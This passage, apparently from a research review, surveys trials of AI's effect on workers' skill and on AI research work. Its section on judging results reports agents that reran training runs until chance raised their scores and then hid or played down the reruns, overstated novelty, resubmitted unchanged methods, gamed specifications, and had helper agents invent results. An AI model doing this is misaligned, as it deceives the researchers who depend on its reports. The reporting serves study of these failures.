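| 90% of the time | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% of the time | 4.9 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 30% of the time | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

In this example, AI narrows the gap as long as it is right more than a third of the time, even though the weak worker hardly ever notices an error. But if each missed error also does 5 points of damage, the AI has to be right more than 60% of the time to narrow the gap. At 55%, the strong worker neither gains nor loses much, and the weak one loses half a point. AI is therefore most likely to widen the gap where it is often wrong and mistakes do a lot of damage.

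Some evidence suggests that less skilled users of AI miss more errors. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) analysed 27,000 conversations with AI from 2023 to 2025. It found at least one sign of failure in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, but in only 24% of the least fluent users'. Fluent users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Only 12% of the least fluent users' failures were visible in the conversation, so most may have gone unnoticed. However, the study inferred fluency from the same conversations, so some users may have seemed more fluent because they noticed and corrected errors.

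Skill with AI can also differ from skill at the job. For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for the others.

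Students who were better at writing instructions for ChatGPT, judging its answers and refining them gained significantly more from it, but students with better grades or more knowledge of the subject did not. Beginners with this skill benefited most, while beginners without it benefited much less. AI could therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak students but create another between those who use AI well and those who don't.

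This result needs confirmation. Twenty students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The paper lists skill with AI among the students' own ratings in one place, but says elsewhere that it was measured from their behaviour. And the outcome was a test of what students had learned, not of how well they could work with AI.

In the same study, some beginners who had ChatGPT also received a list of the main topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45% on the test, compared with 38% for beginners without the list, and their scores varied less. The list seemed to help most those who were worst at using ChatGPT, although both results were only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no measurable difference. If the finding about the list holds up, an employer could reduce the gap between good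 and bad users of AI by making some of the choices for them.

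## Using AI to work outside one's own speciality

AI can also help people do work that someone else would normally do. Some research teams have to wait for a scarce specialist, such as a statistician who must approve an experiment's design before anyone can run it. They would wait less if a colleague could do that work with AI.

Three randomized trials have tested versions of this idea, with management consultants doing data science, IT apprentices doing engineers' work, and staff at a consumer goods company developing products alone instead of in pairs. In each trial, people with AI produced better work than people without it. It is much less clear that the people using AI could tell whether their work was right, and the evidence on whether they learned anything is mixed.

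### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants tasks that the firm would normally bring in a data scientist to do. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. Of the 986 who signed up, 573 began the experiment in spring 2024 and 487 finished.

Half of those who signed up, chosen at random, were to have GPT-4 and a 20-minute course on using it for technical problems. The control group had a course of the same length on using Google and reference sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then did two of these three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

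- **Coding:** write a program in the language Python to clean and combine two sets of data, then identify the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, and interpret charts and measures of error.
- **Prediction:** build a model from past international football results and judge whether it is reliable enough to guide investments.

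BCG data scientists and OpenAI staff designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would give a wrong answer on its own. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points below the data scientists' average the consultants scored. The detailed scores come from an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain | Competent coders with ChatGPT |
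|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | −5 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | −5 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | −20 |

In the earlier version, the researchers wrote that consultants with ChatGPT did as well as data scientists on the coding task. They now reject the hypothesis that these consultants matched the experts, and report parity only on coding and statistics, for consultants who already had some coding skills. The data scientists worked without AI. A team deciding who should do an analysis today would have to compare a novice with AI to an expert with AI, and that gap could be wider than the one in the study.

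The coding score is the share of ten steps that a consultant got right. Only five of the 167 people (3%) who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT got everything right, and nobody in the control group did. The marking was strict, so some of the data scientists may have made mistakes too. But someone who needs the names of five customers can't use a program that does eight steps correctly and then combines the data wrongly.

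Like the clothing case, these tasks lay outside GPT-4's frontier, but this time access to the model helped. One likely reason is that few of the consultants could do data science, so bad advice could not lower their scores much, whereas most could have solved the clothing case alone. GPT-4 could also handle many of the steps in the data science tasks, and each step earned credit.

The gain was largest on coding, perhaps because faulty code often produces an error message that a novice can paste back into ChatGPT, while a bad forecast produces no such warning. This explanation is a guess, because there were only three tasks to compare.

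### Apprentices doing engineers' work

In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (October 2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. Germany standardizes its apprenticeship curricula and exams nationally, so the researchers could tell which tasks went beyond the apprentices' training. They chose one task at the level of the final exam and two based on the work of early-career software or network engineers. The tasks included developing an algorithm to predict purchases and planning a company's move to cloud computing, according to *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, a press release from BIBB, Germany's federal institute for vocational training.

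The apprentices drew lots to decide who could use ChatGPT. The others had no internet access, as in their exams. The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), specified 20 minutes for each of the three tasks and access to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

With ChatGPT, apprentices scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher on the two tasks beyond their training and 44 points higher on the exam-level task within their curriculum. Overall, AI roughly doubled performance. Brosch and colleagues suggest that AI is most useful to people who already know the field. The exam-level task may also have suited ChatGPT better, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

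Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. ChatGPT raised the chance of a substantive answer most on the task where apprentices without AI did worst. Among apprentices who answered, those with AI also scored higher, though this comparison is less reliable because AI changed who answered.

The control group's lack of internet access probably makes the gain look larger than it would be in an office. A working technician without AI can still search the web or read the manual. Wiles and colleagues let their control group do this, so their result is a better guide to what AI adds to the tools people already have.

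Apprentices who rated themselves as better at using AI generally gained more, while those with more schooling before their apprenticeship did not. The ratings covered skills such as writing useful requests and spotting mistakes in AI answers. BIBB reports that 84% of the apprentices used AI at vocational school, but only 16% said the school taught them how.

### One person instead of two at Procter & Gamble

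Product development at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) normally pairs someone from research and development (R&D) with someone from the commercial side. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI could stand in for one of them when the other works alone.

The researchers randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. In a one-day online workshop between May and July 2024, participants worked on a real problem from their own business unit. They listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Those with AI had an hour of training and then used GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July. Experts in business and technology rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

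| Who worked on it | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The estimate for one person with AI is a little higher, but the difference could be due to chance. AI improved individuals' proposals by about 10%, a much smaller gain than on the shoe tasks at BCG, though the scales and graders were different.

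A second person may still help when a company wants one outstanding idea. Pairs with AI were clearly more likely to reach the top 10% than people working alone without AI, but individuals with AI were not clearly more likely to do so. The advantage of pairs with AI over individuals with AI is less certain (p = 0.06).

The same experts rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists market-oriented ones. With AI, both groups produced a largely similar mix. Pairs working without AI tended to produce proposals near the technical or the commercial end of the scale, perhaps because one partner dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly.

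The researchers interpret this as AI helping people think across the boundary between the two functions. But it may only show that participants submitted text from the same model, which would make their proposals similar even if neither specialist had understood the other's field. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, and proposals written with AI resembled each other more in meaning than those written without it.

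*The Cybernetic Teammate* also compares employees who regularly develop new products with those who seldom do. Working alone without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, so there was hardly any gap in individual performance for AI to close. Working alone with AI, the less experienced employees scored 0.32 standard deviations above the baseline, as did pairs without AI that included at least one regular developer. Because the two groups performed so similarly without AI, this match is weak evidence that AI replaced a colleague's expertise.

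AI made the proposals more novel and raised their expected impact, but the experts saw no significant difference in feasibility, even when commercial specialists used AI. The researchers couldn't observe whether any proposal led to a successful product.

### What counted as success

The trials agree that AI widens the range of work people can attempt, but they measured success in different ways.

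| Trial | Model | Help without AI | What earned a high score | Who judged the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4, spring 2024 | Web search and reference sites | Correct steps and answers, or a forecast close to a data scientist's | Marking scheme; GPT-4 Turbo for open answers |
| Brosch and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 planned, late 2025 | No internet | Share of available marks | Scoring for each task |
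| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mid-2024 | A colleague, for those in pairs | Quality in the eyes of experts | Blinded experts in business and technology |

The coding task gives the firmest evidence because it had a right answer. The prediction task had several valid solutions, so Wiles and colleagues scored each forecast by its closeness to the nearest one by a data scientist. An original forecast better than the experts' would have lost marks. At P&G, the scores were informed opinions about untested ideas, so fluent writing could more easily have influenced them. AI users' proposals were more than twice as long as those of people working alone without it. However, longer proposals didn't get better ratings among people without AI, and AI also improved the short initial ideas.

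All of these models are now old. A current model could probably do more of the work in each trial, and might solve the data-science tasks alone. The person would then contribute less to producing the work, so their ability to judge the result would matter more.

### Borrowed and acquired skill

Someone who can do a task with AI has acquired the skill only if they can still do it once the AI is taken away; otherwise, they have borrowed it. Wiles and colleagues compare borrowed skill to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it.

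After their tasks, the consultants answered five questions without ChatGPT, such as how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row and how to filter rows of data in Python. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group. The earlier version of the paper concluded that people retained little or nothing, but the current version states only that there is no evidence of lasting knowledge. The current wording is fairer, because five questions after about three hours of work could easily miss a small gain. The control group had also spent those hours on the same problems with good reference material, so both groups may have learned something.

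The apprentices answered four questions without AI after each task. Those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks. The control groups may explain why this seems to conflict with the consultants' result. ChatGPT may teach people more than struggling without any source of information does, but no more than searching the web does. In both trials, the questions came too soon after the tasks to measure lasting skill.

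Other studies also found mixed results. Brosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with an unrestricted AI tutor later did worse on mathematics exams taken without it. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who handed whole coding tasks to AI worked more productively but learned less. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, AI helped junior patent lawyers most while they had it, but only senior lawyers did better work afterwards without it. Existing knowledge may help people understand why an AI's answer is good, and so learn from it.

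People's goal in using AI probably matters too. The students in Anand and Idan's trial, who did better on the final test with ChatGPT, were using it to learn, whereas the consultants had 90 minutes to deliver a result. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of how practitioners use these tools, describes many people who took on new tasks without improving their own skills. Some felt they had learned less because of pressure to deliver faster with AI.

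A research team may not care whether a biologist learns statistics, as long as the analysis is right. The biologist can rely on AI for the statistics if it remains available and somebody can check the work.

### Knowing whether the work is right

BCG's think tank, the Henderson Institute, warns in an article about the data-science trial that employees may not know enough to notice the tool's mistakes. Over-reliance is harder to avoid outside one's own field because one's judgement there may be no better than the tool's.

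Using ChatGPT left the consultants with a worse idea of its limits. Wiles and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that GPT-4 could solve seven problems, including four that it couldn't, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. For each of those four, consultants who had just spent hours using ChatGPT on tasks it could not do alone put GPT-4's chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

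In the P&G trial, participants with AI were worse at picking their best idea than pairs without it, even though the problems came from their own business. By the experts' ratings, pairs without AI chose the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time. Participants with AI, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The ideas they chose were still better on average because their whole lists were better. AI users were also less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, so they weren't simply overconfident about their own work.

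AI can also help with checking. In the statistics task, consultants had to find errors in AI-written analysis, and access to ChatGPT raised their scores by 20 points. But the questions directed them to particular plans and charts, whereas in ordinary work a novice first has to suspect that something is wrong.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to evaluate what less technical colleagues produce. This changes the specialist's work from doing to checking, which doesn't necessarily save time. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a mathematical model of this cost. If a worker can do a share *x* of tasks alone, and AI lets them attempt a fraction *r* of the rest, the specialist's time per task the worker handles is

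*r*(1 − *x*) × (time to check + error rate × time to correct).

Suppose a worker can do 60 of 100 tasks alone, and AI lets them attempt 20 more, which a specialist then checks. If each check takes 10 minutes, 30% of the results are wrong and each correction takes 40 minutes, the specialist spends an average of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 minutes per task. Doing the task from the start might take the specialist an hour, so they could get through nearly three times as many by checking. But if the only reliable check is to repeat most of the analysis, which takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 57 minutes and almost all of the saving disappears.

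These numbers are invented and assume that the specialist catches every error. They show that a team gains most from letting people use AI outside their speciality when the work is slow to produce but quick to check. Writing a program that must reproduce a known total suits this use better than making a forecast that nobody can test until next year, even if a novice can now make the forecast quickly.

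## Which parts of AI research current models do well and badly

An AI researcher can measure in minutes whether a change makes a training program faster, but may need months to find out whether a new question was worth asking. Current models are very good at much of the work that people can check quickly. Models write most of the code at one leading AI company, and they beat skilled people at some experiments with a fixed goal. They have a mixed record at inventing methods, and they are poor at recognizing that a project is failing and needs a new approach.

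AI research has roughly five parts: writing code, running experiments that someone has specified, proposing ideas, choosing which directions to pursue, and judging results. Most of the evidence on how well models do these comes from comparing their output with a fixed score, the work of a few people, or expert opinion, rather than from randomized trials. It therefore shows what models can do but not how much they help researchers.

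### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, added to its codebase, according to the company's report *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025.

This share counts lines of code without measuring their value, and engineers still set the goals and review the results. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes. In a company test on old code, this reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

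Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. That figure may be too high if Claude judges its own work leniently. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

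OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be due entirely to better models. The agents did far better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the software that runs trained models (25%).

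The randomized trial with experts that is closest to AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but neither result rules out a small slowdown. In February 2026 METR called the new data unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The new trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks AI now likely speeds developers up.

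### Running specified experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

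Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the number 52, because it depends on how inefficient the starting program was. It does not mean that the company can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparisons with the older model and with a person are more informative, because all three started from the same code.

Agents can also manage much longer series of experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and time on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Its goal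 was to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software, but otherwise the agents did the engineering alone. Eleven of the researchers' collaborators had predicted how this would go, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The papers the agents wrote were poor, but for reasons that had little to do with engineering.

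In September 2026, OpenAI announced it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%, which suggests that such a system still needs frequent help, although that rate covers all the tasks researchers chose to assign, not only well-defined ones.

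### Proposing ideas

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents proposed their own hypotheses. People chose the problem, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. They also fixed the score:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. With a hypothetical floor of 60 points and ceiling of 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap.

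Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times the researchers' hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their solution did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to mitigate. An alignment failure is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want, such as deceiving them or agreeing with their mistakes. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

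The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the results together, a method that closed half of the possible gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero. This made it hard to win by exploiting the quirks of one test. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods had no effect, this would happen for all ten failures only about once in 1,000 times.

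The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favored them. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

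Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were all useless, the top score would still be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above zero. For the best of four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one standard deviation. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' gains were not just noise, but this bias still affects the comparison with people.

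The contest is therefore stronger evidence about fast trial and error than about the quality of ideas. On the four failures where at least one acceptable human idea scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake it. They should have won sooner if their ideas had been much better than the researchers'. Their methods were also conventional. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, 98% used the same basic approach. On two failures, an AI judge scored the winning methods 39 and 42 for novelty, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas.

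Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 such runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point, and the two sets did about equally well. When results can be scored well and experiments are quick, an expert's first suggestion may add little, because the agents soon try many others.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit, so the small gap is weak evidence about behaviour that the audit doesn't cover.

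In a harder test of invention, the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch compared the results with a human-made method that neither model had seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets a single score for each attempt, so it doesn't learn which step was wrong. The human-made method also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, to work out what to change.

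On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Unless Epoch had an unrestricted version, the Fable 5 result may understate what the underlying model could do.

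A shortage of ideas does not fully explain these failures. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text in a separate experiment, but none of the three matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Knowing a good idea was not enough for these models, although models do very well at optimizing a program that already works.

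### Choosing directions

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested began with good hypotheses but dropped them too soon. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers found these hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It had tested them with a few small experiments, mostly on artificial data. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas and rejected them on weak evidence, they ended up with the least interesting ones. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

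The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a tiny sample, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Still, a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced most of the same problems. That agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, by spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

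Anthropic tested smaller choices of direction. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. For each one, it showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

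The progress between models is informative, but 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone astray, which makes almost any alternative look good. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work and there were no ties, researchers would have to go astray in over two-thirds of cases for Claude's choice to be better more than half the time.

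Larger choices seem even harder for current models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still had large gaps. The company thought people were still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. This was a general assessment, not the result of a test like the one on next steps.

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because researchers may prefer to do that planning themselves.

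### Judging results

Agents can catch some errors in their own research. In the project on tables, a new experiment seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, noticed every time.

Current models are worse at interpreting correct results. After a handful of signals failed to detect that the data had changed, the agent concluded that no signal inside the model could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

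The agents could have known that their papers were weak, because their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewer read only the finished paper, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did, such as hand-picked examples. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer may reject everything, since it never saw a good paper from these agents.

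Epoch's two agents, Sol and Fable 5, misrepresented their results more seriously. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Sol didn't mention the reruns in its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both also overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye had to check everything, which removed much of the benefit of delegating.

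Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating produced a method they reported as the winner, but they had built several defences, including hidden test data and a second model that inspected the code before each run. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no agent hiding or distorting results to make its paper look better. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them. The results may differ because the other two studies gave agents a noisy score to raise, so repeating a run could increase it by chance.

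### Is cheap checking the dividing line?

One hypothesis is that models do well at the parts of research where someone can easily check success. One reason, from Karpathy's argument about training discussed earlier, is that models can practise such tasks many times. Another is that, even without extra practice, an agent with an easy, reliable check can make many attempts and keep the best.

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

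1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%. Then 150 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If each test takes so many resources that the agent can run only 30, the chance falls to 45%. Without any way to check the results, extra attempts are useless because nobody knows which one to keep.

The check also has to be accurate. In the same example, about three of the 150 attempts are good. If the check wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, about seven of those pass too, so most of the attempts that pass are bad.

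| Task | Source | How people or programs checked success | Result | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a training program | Anthropic | Timer and correctness tests | 52 times as fast | Yes |
| Supervising a strong model with a weak one | Anthropic | Automatic score | 97% of the gap recovered | Yes |
| Reducing alignment failures | Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, after 30 minutes of training | Beat untested human ideas on all seven failures compared | Yes |
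| Inventing a training method | Owen and Bye | Automatic score, after costly and noisy training | At most 15% of the human gain, after adjusting for time | Partly |
| Writing software that runs trained models | EconoTimes | OpenAI's estimate of unaided success | 25% | Probably not |
| Answering an open research question | Kirgis and colleagues | Review by experts | Both papers rejected | Yes |

Most of the results fit the pattern that models do better when success is easy to check. Claude's success in finding the cause of the crashing jobs fits too. Anthropic describes such problems as open-ended, and nobody knew the answer in advance, but anyone could see whether the jobs stopped crashing.

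Epoch's experiment is harder for the hypothesis to explain. A computer scored the methods, so a simple version of the hypothesis predicts success. But each test required training a model, which uses a lot of GPU time, whereas Chen's agents could test a method in half an hour. Random variation was also large enough to make a useless method look good. The hypothesis therefore works better if "cheap" takes into account the GPU time needed to repeat a test enough times to tell a real gain from luck. Even then, it doesn't explain why models struggled when they already knew the human method and only had to make it work.

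The low success rate on software that runs trained models also fits the hypothesis poorly, because engineers can usually test such software. But some faults may appear only on large clusters or under heavy use, so checking may take more work than it seems. These tasks may also be harder than others.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests another limit. Its AI reviewer was cheap and reached the correct verdict, but the agents' papers hardly improved. An agent can tell from a measured time or a benchmark score whether a small change has helped, but not from a reviewer that keeps answering "weak reject", especially if the paper needs a different experiment rather than a better version of the current one.

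A check that is quick to run can also measure the wrong thing. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a blog post, tested how quickly models could train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU. Fable 5 led both in speed and in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of the task while defeating its purpose. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimized for only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in safety research that people find hard to evaluate, convincing results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

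The apparent divide between the work agents do well and the work they do badly may come partly from how researchers set their tests. Chen's agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been able to revise, while those in the open-ended study had to match papers that experts had worked on for months. The open-ended tasks also took longer and needed more originality. Any of these differences could make agents look worse on work that takes a lot of resources to check.

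Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same problem to two groups of identical agents. Agents in one group would see their score after every attempt, while those in the other would have to choose one method without seeing any scores. If the agents with scores did much better, trial and error would explain much of the advantage. If both groups did well, the models' skill would matter more, whether it came from practice on checkable problems or from something else.

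## From uneven task gains to a forecast of research speed

AI will speed up research by much less than it speeds up the tasks it does best, because the other tasks still take as long as before. How much less depends on how much of the work those other tasks make up, whether researchers can work around them, and how long it takes to find the AI's mistakes. No randomized trial has measured the speedup of a whole research programme, so forecasters have to estimate it from its parts.

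### The speedup of a whole working week

Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and task *i* takes up a share *s*ᵢ of that time. If AI makes the task *k*ᵢ times faster, it takes 100 × *s*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ hours. Adding up all the tasks gives the new length of the project, and dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup of the whole:

*S* = 1 / (sum of *s*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a hypothetical researcher's week. The speedup for writing matches the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's trial (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). The other numbers are made up.

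| Activity | Share of the old week | Speedup | Time it now takes, as a share of the old week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 4 | 10% |
| Writing | 20% | 1.67 | 12% |
| Waiting for experiments | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| Judgement | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Whole week | 100% | 1.6 | 62% |

The researcher does the same work in 62% of the time, a speedup of 1.6. A common mistake is to average the four speedups, weighted by each task's share of the original week, which would give 2.3. This overstates the gain because the fast tasks take up little of the new week.

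Making coding instant would raise the speedup only to 1.9, because coding now takes only a tenth of the old week's hours. Making judgement 1.67 times as fast would have the same effect.

AI can also lengthen the tasks it doesn't do. If faster coding gives the researcher more code and results to review, so that judgement takes 30% longer, the speedup falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Anthropic has run into this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

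### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of work as before. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. A researcher who can code four times faster may test an idea with a quick program instead of thinking about it for a day.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) shows that this couldn't have happened if the mix of coding and other work had stayed fixed. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and coding became instant, they could do at most twice as much of everything else, so with a fixed mix they would need only twice as much code.

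Kwa therefore uses a formula that lets the mix change, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

total output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is 0.5 and they do no more of the other work, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Applied to the invented week, this kind of formula gives a speedup of 1.9 instead of 1.6. But it also implies that instant coding would make research infinitely fast, so it is a poor guide to very large speedups.

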